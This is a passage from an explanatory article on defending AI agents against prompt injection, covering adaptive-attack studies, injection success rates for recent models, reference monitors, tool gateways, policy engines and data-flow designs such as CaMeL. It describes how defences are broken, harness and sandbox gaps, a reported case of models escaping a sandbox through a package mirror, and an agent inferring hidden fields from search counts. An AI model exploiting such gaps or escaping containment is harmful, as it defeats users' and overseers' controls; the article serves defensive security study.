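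In the original tests, the best agents completed less than 66% of the user tasks when nobody attacked them. Attacks against those agents succeeded in less than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the tool results. Weaker models sometimes looked safer because they could not carry out the attacker's task.

The attacks in these tests followed fixed templates that didn't change after a failed attempt, and the success rates counted one attempt per case. AgentDojo is meant to be extended with stronger attacks, and in January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute reported that it had added some. Against an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. When the institute allowed 25 attempts at each case, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

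### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities published *The Attacker Moves Second*, the most thorough study of this kind. They selected twelve published defences against injections and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included special prompts, training methods, classifiers and hidden test instructions that reveal whether outside text has diverted the model.

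The researchers attacked each defence with a program that proposed hostile texts, ran them against the defended model, scored how close each one came to succeeding, and used the scores to write the next batch. Depending on the defence, the program used the model's internal calculations, reinforcement learning, or a language model to find better attacks. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

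Adaptive attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. *Spotlighting*, a Microsoft method that marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, had reduced attack success rates from over 50% to under 2% in its designers' experiments. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 95% of the time, and against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time in AgentDojo. PIGuard, the most resistant of four classifiers, let through 71% of attacks. The human participants defeated every defence in their competition.

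These percentages measure what a determined attacker can eventually achieve, not how many hostile emails get through on an ordinary day. The attackers knew which defence they faced and could query it many times, while the sender of a single email usually can't see why it failed. But it would be unwise to rely on this difference, because anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant, practise against a copy of the defence and then send the victim only the text that worked.

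The study also explains why new defences often look better than they are. Researchers usually test a defence with attacks that predate it. An attack success rate near zero then shows only that the old attacks no longer work, and attackers will respond by writing new ones.

Developers have started to build adaptive attackers into training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. The company built it partly because its latest models scored so high on common robustness tests that the tests could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Training against such an attacker makes the attacks it finds less effective, but how well this protects against human attackers depends on how many of their methods it can find.

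### Injection results for the models of 2026

Anthropic publishes success rates for repeated attack attempts. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that adapts to the model's responses. VentureBeat collected the results for that model. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) took figures for two later models from the system card for Claude Fable 5, which is the developer's report on its pre-release tests.

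| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, with extra safeguards | up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The same weights did far worse when they controlled a screen than when they edited code, so a single injection score for a model means little. The screen test may also have used as few as 14 scenarios, since its rates of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14 in which an attack succeeded. The coding results don't prove that Opus 4.8 was easier to deceive than Opus 4.6, because Anthropic may have strengthened its attacks between the two tests.

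Fable 5's rate in coding is about a fifth of Opus 4.8's. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions on use, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the model similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. The company ran its agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The card also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so progress on injection tests doesn't guarantee progress on related problems.

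Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, which arrive in the chat, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which arrive through tools, in tests OpenAI published on 7 October. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 287 times as often as direct ones (2.87% versus 0.01%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same pattern in the previous generation. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, the larger model in the family, significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can't be ranked against Anthropic's because a robustness score alone doesn't show what happens when an attacker adapts and tries again.

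Both companies released newer models in November. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 again includes a section on injection in agents, and Mowshowitz reviews the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra. The attack success rates measured for the earlier models can't be assumed to apply to these ones, because new training or a new harness can make a model more or less resistant.

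Outside testers still find attacks that work. PromptArmor built a benchmark from attacks it had seen in practice and applied it to long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has an interest in that finding because it sells protection against such risks, but it verifies success with fixed checks instead of using a language model to judge it.

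### What a 1% success rate means

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

P(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this gives

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 1%, the developer would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%.

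A published rate means something very different depending on whether it is a share of attempts or a share of scenarios. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, the formula gives a 56% chance of a break-in over 200 attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, it already includes the retries and is a far stronger result.

In practice, repeated attacks aren't independent. When Opus 4.6 was controlling a screen, an attacker's first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, attackers would have a 99% success rate after only 25 tries, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others very hard, and repeating an attack that has no chance achieves nothing. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that the attack always works in one scenario out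 of a hundred and never works in the rest. A hundred attempts at a randomly chosen scenario would then succeed only 1% of the time.

An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The 63% therefore only illustrates how quickly small risks can grow, and a developer who wants to know the risk from a persistent attacker has to measure it.

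Attackers can also spread their attempts over many people. If a million assistants read the same hostile web page and each follows it with a probability of 0.01%, the expected number of victims is

1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100.

This calculation requires only that many assistants read the page, not that their outcomes be independent. The attacker doesn't care which hundred users lose their data.

### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

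The case for accepting some risk starts from the fact that people also fall for fraudulent emails, and companies still let their employees read email. Over a year, the expected loss is

*N* × *p* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of attacks that reach the assistant, *p* is the share that succeed, and *L* is the average loss from a success. If *p* falls from 2% to 0.4%, the expected loss falls by four-fifths, even though attacks remain possible. For an assistant that summarises news articles, *L* may be no more than the cost of a misleading summary. An assistant that saves its user several hours a week could easily be worth that.

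The comparison with employees is imperfect because employees vary, and a fraudulent email that deceives one may not deceive the next. Millions of assistants, however, may run on identical weights, so a text that works on one copy has a good chance of working on many. Attackers can test texts beforehand, and once they find one that works, they will use it as widely as possible, which raises *N*. A success rate measured last month, before anyone had found that text, would then be too low.

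Writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the weakness may never be eliminated as completely as SQL injection can be. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting the older term *confused deputy* for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy by correcting the code, but a language model's confusion comes from the way it processes all its input. David C therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to distrust products that promise to stop them entirely. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may not be a good use for a language model.

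In its last step, a standard language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability greater than zero, so training can make a harmful call extremely rare but can't rule it out the way a constrained decoder can. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, under certain assumptions about how a model combines good and bad behaviour. If the model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt makes the bad behaviour likely, and longer prompts can make it likelier still. The theorem doesn't show that an attacker could find that prompt with reasonable effort. It also doesn't apply to every possible model design, and David C likewise writes about current models.

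In December 2025, OpenAI similarly wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to scams, when it described its work on protecting the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that about 1% of attacks on its own browser agent succeeded, and called that a meaningful risk. The developers and the National Cyber Security Centre therefore disagree less about whether injections will continue to succeed than about which jobs an assistant should do in the meantime.

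The formula for expected loss can settle that disagreement for a particular assistant. Suppose 1,000 hostile messages reach it each year and 0.1% of them succeed, so one succeeds each year. If the assistant can only draft replies for the user to read, that success wastes a few minutes of the user's time. If it can pay invoices of up to £20,000 without asking, the loss could be £20,000 a year with the same weights and the same success rate. Better training lowers *p*, but *L* depends on what the assistant has permission to do.

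## Permission checks, credentials and sandboxes outside the model

The developer of the assistant that can pay invoices of up to £20,000 could lower the limit to £200 or allow payments only to suppliers already on file. A program outside the model would enforce either rule.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it couldn't trust every program they ran. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what became the standard solution, the *reference monitor*, which sits between programs and the data they request and allows or refuses each request.

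A reference monitor has to meet three requirements. Every request must pass through it, the programs it controls must have no way to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

In many agent designs, the permission check can be bypassed, altered, or not verified. An agent with a command line can send mail without passing the harness's check on `send_email`, and an agent that can edit the list of approved addresses can add one. If the check is a language model, nobody can verify it by reading its billions of weights.

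The size requirement is another reason to keep the monitor out of the harness's main code. Joshi reports that the functions that run an agent's loop grow past a thousand lines. Comparing a recipient with a list takes only a few lines, and a developer can put them in a small separate program that all outgoing mail must pass through.

### The confused deputy

A monitor can meet all three requirements and still check the wrong party's permissions. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the compiler had permission to write to the billing file because it recorded how much computing time each customer used.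 When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the write, so the debugging output replaced the bills.

The compiler had some permissions of its own and others from the customer, and the file name didn't show which applied. An email assistant has the same problem when a stranger's message leads it to forward the user's payslip. The mail service allows this because its check confirms that the assistant has permission to send the user's files.

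Hardy's subtitle suggests that this is why *capabilities* might have been invented. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of its name, and a customer who wasn't allowed to change the billing file would have no capability for it. This wouldn't help if the compiler already held a capability for the billing file and used it whenever a customer gave the file's name.

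*Least privilege* limits what a confused deputy can do by giving each component only the permissions its present task needs. *Protection of Information*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 summary of design principles, lists it alongside refusing access by default and checking every access. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that users will bypass protection that is too inconvenient. To send the September invoice, an assistant needs to read one file and write to one address, once. Many assistants instead hold a token that gives access to the whole mailbox for months.

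### One call through the checks

Suppose the model has written the `send_email` call for the invoice, and a small program called a gateway sits between the harness and the mail service.

The gateway first has to establish which agent is calling and for which user. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026), engineers at the data company Redpanda say the platform should attach this identity outside the call's arguments. If the model could fill in a field such as `"user": "finance director"`, instructions in a hostile email could cause it to enter a false identity. Uppala's gateway reads the agent's role from a signed token instead.

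The gateway then compares the call with a policy, which might read:

```text
allow send_email if
    the agent is "invoice-assistant" and the user is number 4182
    and "to" is on the user's list of accountants
    and "attachment_id" is the file the user chose
    and this task has not yet sent an email
refuse everything else
```

The line about the attachment is the hardest to enforce. The program has the file number if the user clicked on the September invoice. But if the user typed a sentence, a model had to infer which file the user meant, so the gateway has no independent record to compare with the call.

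If the policy allows the call, the gateway adds the credential, ideally a token that permits one email to one address and expires within a minute. OAuth, a widely used standard for such tokens, lets services limit what a token covers. Millstone and colleagues point out that this works only if the service issuing the token has information about the agent's task and the service receiving it enforces the limits. When a token covers a whole mailbox, as many still do, the gateway has to restrict the recipients itself.

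NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* argues that a narrowly scoped credential limits the harm, but keeping the credential out of the agent's reach creates a stronger boundary. NVIDIA has an interest in this argument because it makes OpenShell, a runtime that enforces this kind of control. A policy check is still needed when the credential is hidden, because the model can still request actions that use it.

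The tool's code runs next, and it needs its own limits because it may do more than its description says. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as writing text to a file, whose code also sends the tool's name and the length of the text to a metrics service. A gateway that checks only the tool's name and arguments would approve the call without detecting this second effect.

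A sandbox around the whole tool server could block that network connection. But the server may handle several users and tasks at once, and one fixed rule can't suit them all. Adam and colleagues propose that developers put a small sandbox around each file or network operation and configure it separately for each call. An automatic analysis of the code then checks for any operations the developer left unprotected. So far they have tried this on one real MCP server, where the analysis found unprotected operations.

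Finally, the gateway logs the caller, the call, the decision and the result. The harness's own reports aren't enough. In a test by Joshi, Joshi's own desktop harness, Crewroom, reported that a command had timed out after 45 seconds, but the command kept running and finished. A log from the mail service or the gateway would show what took effect.

### Removing, forbidding or refusing a tool

A developer who doesn't want an agent to issue refunds can leave the refund tool out of the context, forbid refunds in the prompt, or write code that rejects the call.

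| Method | What the model sees | If the model writes the call anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the definition | No refund tool | The call may still run, unless a later check stops it |
| Forbid it in the prompt | The tool and the prohibition | The call runs |
| Refuse it at execution | The tool, then an error message | The call does not run |

Removing a tool's definition doesn't stop the model from writing the tool's name, which it might invent or copy from a hostile document. Uppala's gateway therefore gives the agent a list of permitted tools and also checks each call before passing it on.

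In Uppala's experiment, models given a list of permitted tools in the prompt made unauthorised calls at rates of 4.0% to 37.0%, against zero with filtering outside the model. The list greatly reduced the rate for two of the three models. Lee and Lee misreport this result, citing 48.5% to 68.5% as the rate "under prompt-only control". Uppala's own abstract also misreports it, saying that nearly the same range held "even when explicitly instructed not to". The paper's method and results table show that these higher rates came from models that had received no guidance about which tools to use.

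The most effective requests claimed authority, such as by saying the sender was the chief financial officer and was overriding the access controls. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool in 96% of these cases without guidance, and in 22% with the list in the prompt. Removing the tool prevents the call regardless of the job title the sender claims.

Shortening the list also changed how the models handled ordinary requests. Compared with the prompt alone, filtering raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on permitted tasks from 77.9% to 82.1%, but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The gateway didn't refuse any permitted calls, so the models must have chosen differently among the tools available to them. When none of its tools fitted, Qwen correctly made no call in 86% of cases, up from 35%. Filtering took about 1.5 milliseconds in Uppala's tests, which is negligible compared with the time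 a model takes to reply.

Uppala's gateway allows or blocks a tool call based on the tool's category, without checking the arguments. It can stop an analytics agent from issuing refunds, but it won't stop a payments agent from refunding the wrong customer.

When a gateway refuses a call, the model receives an error message and may try another way to do the same thing. Joshi recommends that the message state who or what refused the call and that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" encourages retries. Whether clearer wording reduces retries is an open question, so the gateway also has to block other ways of performing the same action.

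### Policy engines and who writes their rules

*Progent* (2025) describes a policy engine for agents whose rules allow or forbid calls according to the tool's name and arguments. The engine blocks any call that matches no rule, and it always returns the same decision for the same call under the same rules.

A fixed list of rules can't cover every task, so Progent has a language model write the policy and update it during the task. In the invoice example, the policy might at first allow only the two lookups. Once `find_contact` has returned the accountant's address, an update could allow one email to that address. But if a hostile email influences the update, the engine will consistently enforce the wrong rule. Progent limits this risk by checking whether newly generated rules narrow the agent's permissions, according to Millstone and colleagues.

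Lee and Lee propose that a person approve every policy an agent drafts, but they show that reviewing the text of the rules isn't enough. They made 90 edits to a data-sharing agreement and evaluated each on 344,512 requests. Six edits changed only the stated sensitivity of a data field. All six changed what the system allowed, but a program that looked for changes in the policy text missed them. Similarly, in the invoice example, someone could add a stranger to the user's list of accountants without changing the rule that restricts email to accountants.

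Different applications also need different rules. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for a harness to suit each combination of model and application. Each candidate harness combines code that controls the calls with written instructions for the models. One AI component proposes a design, and another, which hasn't seen the test cases, rejects rules that depend on details such as a particular file name. The system then tests the remaining designs on both attacks and ordinary tasks, so a harness can't score well by refusing everything.

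These results are averages over 15 combinations of model and application. The direct attacks are harmful requests from the user, and the indirect attacks are prompt injections.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 40.4% | 83.1% |
| Progent | 14.7% | 6.3% | 56.4% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 12.6% | 7.4% | 79.8% |

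The two defences stopped similar shares of attacks, but the agents completed far more work with EvoSafeHarness. The comparison favours EvoSafeHarness because Li and colleagues searched for a new harness for each combination but used the same Progent setup throughout. The results still show how much a badly fitting policy can reduce an agent's usefulness.

SafeHarness, from Lin and colleagues, adds protections at four stages. It filters incoming text, judges each proposed call, restricts the tools, and saves the system's state to restore after an attack. Its permission tokens expire after a set time or number of calls, and a cryptographic check detects whether anyone has altered a tool's definition. When it detects an attack, it also temporarily withdraws the riskier tools. On average, SafeHarness reduced attack success by about 42% and unsafe behaviour by about 38%. Attacks can still get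 through, partly because another language model makes some of the decisions and can also be wrong.

### Filtering what the model receives

An agent can also do harm by reading too much. If it retrieves a customer record that contains a password, the password enters its context, and the agent may later include it in an email. Millstone and colleagues therefore built a gateway that also changes the data on its way back to the model. It can narrow a search, remove records or fields from the result, and mask passwords within text.

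The data owner limits what any agent may see or change. Each agent also has its own policy, which can tighten those limits but never loosen them, so a developer's mistake in that policy can't give the agent more access than the owner allowed.

Millstone and colleagues tested the gateway with four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business programs for tracking work. They counted a failure if protected data entered the model's context or appeared verbatim in its answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. In the comparisons below, the prompt contained six rules about handling data.

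| Outcome | No rules or gateway | Rules in the prompt | Rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Agent did the requested job | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The rules in the prompt made the models reveal much less in their answers but hardly changed what data they read. The gateway acted before the data reached the models. A separate language model that reviewed the agent's messages did little better than the prompt rules, because it received the messages only after the tools had run.

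The fall in completed jobs from 79.1% to 60.9% is partly intended, because the policy denied ten of the 71 tasks and held two more for a decision. The researchers mostly chose tasks that the policy would affect, and only five were supposed to pass through unchanged. The figures therefore don't show how often the gateway would interfere with ordinary work. The simulated services also mishandled some searches in 116 trials, but excluding those trials barely changed the estimated benefit.

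Some information leaked even though the gateway worked as designed. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full gateway, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched on a hidden field and read the number of matches. By narrowing the search each time, it could learn about the field's value without seeing it. Rounding the counts or limiting the number of searches might reduce this leak, but the researchers tested neither.

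### What a valid token allows

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a reference monitor for an agent that manages files. The monitor has two checks. The first verifies records in the agent's memory, each of which a trusted program signs with a code computed from the contents and a secret key. An attacker who lacks the key can't forge or change a record without the monitor detecting it. The second check requires a token for every deletion. The token covers one folder and is hidden from the model.

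Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 of them, the record was forged, altered, replayed or unsigned, and the monitor rejected all 750 before any model ran. The agents removed no file outside a token's permitted folder in any trial.

Another set of trials recreated the confused deputy problem. A trusted source had signed text requesting an unwanted deletion, and the software held a valid token for the folder `/workspace/temp`.

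| Where the unwanted deletion was aimed | Trials | Attempts by the model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the folder | 36 | 31 | No files deleted |
| Outside it, through a path that climbs out of the folder | 36 | 21 | No files deleted |
| Outside it, through a link placed in the folder | 36 | 34 | No files deleted |
| Inside the folder | 42 | 41 | Files deleted in 31 trials |

The monitor followed its policy in every row. The signature proved where the record came from, and the token permitted deletions in that folder, but neither showed whether the user wanted the file deleted.

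In the trials with links, a link in `/workspace/temp` led to the project's main directory. Leong's monitor refused all 34 attempts because it checked where the link led. A check that looked only at the text of the path would have allowed them all, because every path began with the permitted folder.

These results show that the code worked on the cases Leong tried, but they don't measure how well it would resist someone trying to bypass it. The check is written to reject records with invalid signatures, so 750 rejections are little more evidence than a few would be. In separate tests, Leong found that the monitor accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future, and fixed the error. Leong didn't test stolen keys or simultaneous requests. Three calls from Gemini also named a code-execution tool that the monitor didn't cover. Nothing ran, because the test environment only returned a dummy result,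 but a real tool that bypassed the monitor would break the rule that every request must pass through the monitor.

Leong reports that a limit on reply length had cut off many of Claude's calls. With a higher limit, the agents carried out 144 of 150 legitimate deletions, up from 120, and 36 of 42 unwanted deletions inside the folder, up from 31.

These figures come from a corrected version, dated 20 October 2026, in which Leong withdrew several claims. The first version said the code and data were public, but they weren't. The corrected version doesn't include them either, so other researchers can't yet repeat the trials.

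### Why code can check scope but not always purpose

A monitor's decision is a function *g*(*a*, *s*) of the call, *a*, and any other facts the monitor can read, *s*, such as the caller's identity and the token's limits. Suppose that in one case the user wants an old report deleted, and in another the instruction to delete it comes from a hostile note. If *a* and *s* are the same in both cases, the monitor must either allow both deletions or block both, whatever rule it uses.

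A developer can sometimes solve this by adding to *s*. If the user selects a file on the screen, the program can issue a token for that file alone, so a model following a hostile note can't use the token to delete another file. It can also help to label each piece of data with its source, or to ask the user to approve the deletion. But if the user has only typed "clear out the files I don't need", the program has no complete list of those files to check against, so a model or person has to interpret the request.

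A series of calls can also be harmful even when each call is acceptable. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file from another project, and later to publish the new project on GitHub. Both steps are allowed, but the file contains a private key, so publishing the project makes the key public. The researchers saw Claude Haiku 4.5 do this with no attacker involved.

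To catch such a case, the monitor has to keep a record of earlier calls and detect harmful combinations. A rule could block publication after the agent has copied a secret into the project, but it would need a reliable way to detect secrets. Li and colleagues give an example from finance, where individually permitted trades can add up to wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to create false activity. They also found that two older defences made no difference in telecom tests, where the harmful actions used ordinary customer-service tools.

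### Flaws in the harness itself

The discussion so far assumes that the checks work as intended. Joshi's catalogue of 30 design decisions in agent harnesses describes many ways they can fail.

One difficulty with permission checks comes from shell commands, the typed instructions that operating systems accept. To avoid asking the user about every harmless command, many harnesses keep a list of command forms that may run without approval. The harness interprets a command's text to work out what it does, and the shell then interprets the same text by its own rules. If the two interpretations differ, the harness may approve what looks like a request to list files while the shell runs something else. Even a command that only reads can be unsafe. For example, checking a project's status in a folder that an attacker has prepared can start a program named in the folder's settings.

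Joshi's solution uses two checks. A strict check approves a command only if it interprets every character exactly as the shell will, and a broad check blocks anything that might be dangerous. The harness prompts the user about all other commands, which means more prompts about harmless ones.

Sandbox rules have gaps too, because they often apply to paths and not to the files themselves. If a rule only blocks reading a credential file at its usual path, a program that can move the file can read it under another name, so the rule must also block moving the file or any folder above it. A sandbox around shell commands doesn't cover tools that run inside the harness, such as its file reader, so an agent that can't print a key from the shell may still be able to open it with that tool.

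Extensions are another weak point, because a project folder may contain settings that start a program, connect a tool server or allow certain commands. A harness that applies these settings as soon as the user opens the folder lets the folder's author grant permissions to their own code. Joshi recommends ignoring the settings until the user says they trust the folder. Even then, a harness may check that the settings haven't changed but overlook a change in the script they start.

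Keys can also leak through environment variables, the named values that an operating system passes to each program it starts. If the harness keeps an API key in one, every command the agent runs may inherit it. Joshi suggests removing variables whose names suggest they hold secrets and passing the harness's own keys through memory or a private channel.

Joshi then scored Crewroom against a checklist of the 30 items. Eleven items held, 14 did not, and 5 were not tested. Nine of the 30 items concern permissions and trust.

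| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Firm refusals come before modes, extensions and approvals | Did not hold |
| Commands run unasked only if the harness reads them exactly | Did not hold |
| Login keys stay hidden from every tool | Did not hold |
| The harness marks outside text as data | Did not hold |
| Work that nobody is watching can't use permissions that need approval | Held |
| Extensions do nothing until the user trusts the folder | Held |
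| The model can't change saved permissions | Held |
| Sandbox rules also cover moved files and links | Not tested |
| Approval requests show the harness's own warning first | Not tested |

Joshi wrote the checklist, built the harness and did the scoring, and nobody else checked the verdicts. An item failed if any part of it failed, and most tests ran only once. The result doesn't show how Crewroom compares with other products, or how often attackers exploit such flaws. But it does show that a developer who had listed these problems in detail still had four of them in their own software's permission checks.

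Security fixes can cause new problems. One change to Crewroom passed a security review and hid files that might contain credentials, but agents working in a subfolder then couldn't read settings that the project needed. Joshi now recommends testing every security change on a fixed set of ordinary tasks as well as on attacks. People will turn off protection that keeps breaking their work, and Joshi recalls that in every tested harness with a fully permissive mode, choosing that mode also turned off the sandbox.

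NVIDIA argues that harnesses are a poor place for a security guarantee because developers design them to be modified. It recommends starting the whole harness inside a runtime that controls its files, network connections and credentials, instead of letting the harness decide when to use a sandbox. If the harness then misreads a command, the command can still reach only what the runtime permits.

The runtime's limits can also fail. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox through a package mirror, a permitted server that holds copies of software for installation. Lee and Lee recount that the models exploited previously unknown flaws in the mirror. So whoever sets up a sandbox has to secure the services on its permitted list as carefully as the sandbox itself.

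## Tracking where data came from before it reaches an action

Checks on single calls can miss a harmful combination, as with the agent that copied a private key into a project and later published it. Similarly, an assistant with permission to open the user's payslip and to email a colleague can email the payslip to that colleague. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sandbox also misses this leak, because the agent has permission for both operations and the harm comes from data moving between them.

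Software outside the model needs a record of where the email's contents came from in order to block it. Without such a record, a developer can still avoid giving one agent a dangerous combination of tools.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the combination of three capabilities that lets an outsider steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The invoice assistant has all three as soon as it can read incoming mail. A stranger can then email it an instruction to read the user's documents and send their contents out with `send_email`.

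Developers easily overlook some of the ways data can leave the system. An agent can put stolen data into the web address of an image that the user's app then loads, or into a link that the user clicks. Willison also describes an attack on GitHub's MCP server, which combined all three features. An agent using the server could read public issue reports that anyone can write, open private code, and publish proposed changes. Users can create the same combination by connecting several MCP servers, even if each server is harmless alone.

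Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions like deleting a file. For an email assistant, the rule leaves three designs, each omitting a different property.

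| What the developer restricts | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from new customers |
| Private data | The assistant works in a test environment | Access to the real invoice |
| Outgoing actions | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Unsupervised mail to anyone new |

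Meta also allows an agent to switch designs during a session. For example, it can browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because hostile text from the web may still be in the context.

Both rules treat a session as a whole, so they are easy to apply but coarse. An assistant that has read one newsletter counts as exposed, even if the newsletter had no effect on the recipient or attachment of the next email. A system that tracks each value separately can allow that email.

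### One model that plans and one that reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email and names the result `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the text and stores it under that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model outputs "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller replaces `$VAR2` with the summary on the user's screen.

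An injection in the email can make the summary false, but it can't add a tool call. The controller may pass an answer back to the privileged model only if it can verify the answer, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if a programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model, or if a user pastes hostile text into a request.

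*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a further weakness of dividing work between a privileged model and a quarantined one. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the controller then sends the document there without any change to the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also finds, using computer-checked proofs, that the division stops injected calls but not injected content in a value that the plan uses.

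### The invoice request in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL to close this gap. It keeps the two models and adds labels, called *capabilities*, to the data. These differ from the tokens that Hardy's compiler needed. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes CaMeL's capabilities as tags that record where a value came from and who may read it.

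Suppose the user writes, "Send the September invoice to our accountant. The new address is in the latest email about the accounts." A stranger sent that email. The privileged model receives only the user's request and the tool definitions, and turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
invoice = find_file("September invoice")
message = find_email("accounts", latest=True)
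address = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Find the accountant's address in: {message}",
    output_schema=EmailStr)
send_email(
    to=address,
    subject="September invoice",
    body="Please find the September invoice attached.",
    attachment_id=invoice)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. Each time a line produces a value, the interpreter works out its labels from the values that went into it. The labels might be:

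| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The subject and body | The user's request | Anyone |
| `invoice` | The user's documents | The user and the accountant's known address |
| `message` | A stranger's email | The user and the stranger |
| `address` | A stranger's email, through the quarantined model | The user and the stranger |

Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter calls a policy. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a CaMeL policy is a Python function that receives the tool call with its arguments and labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. In plain words, the policy here could be:

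```text
refuse send_email if
    "to" comes from an untrusted source, or
    the recipient is not a permitted reader of the attachment
otherwise allow it
```

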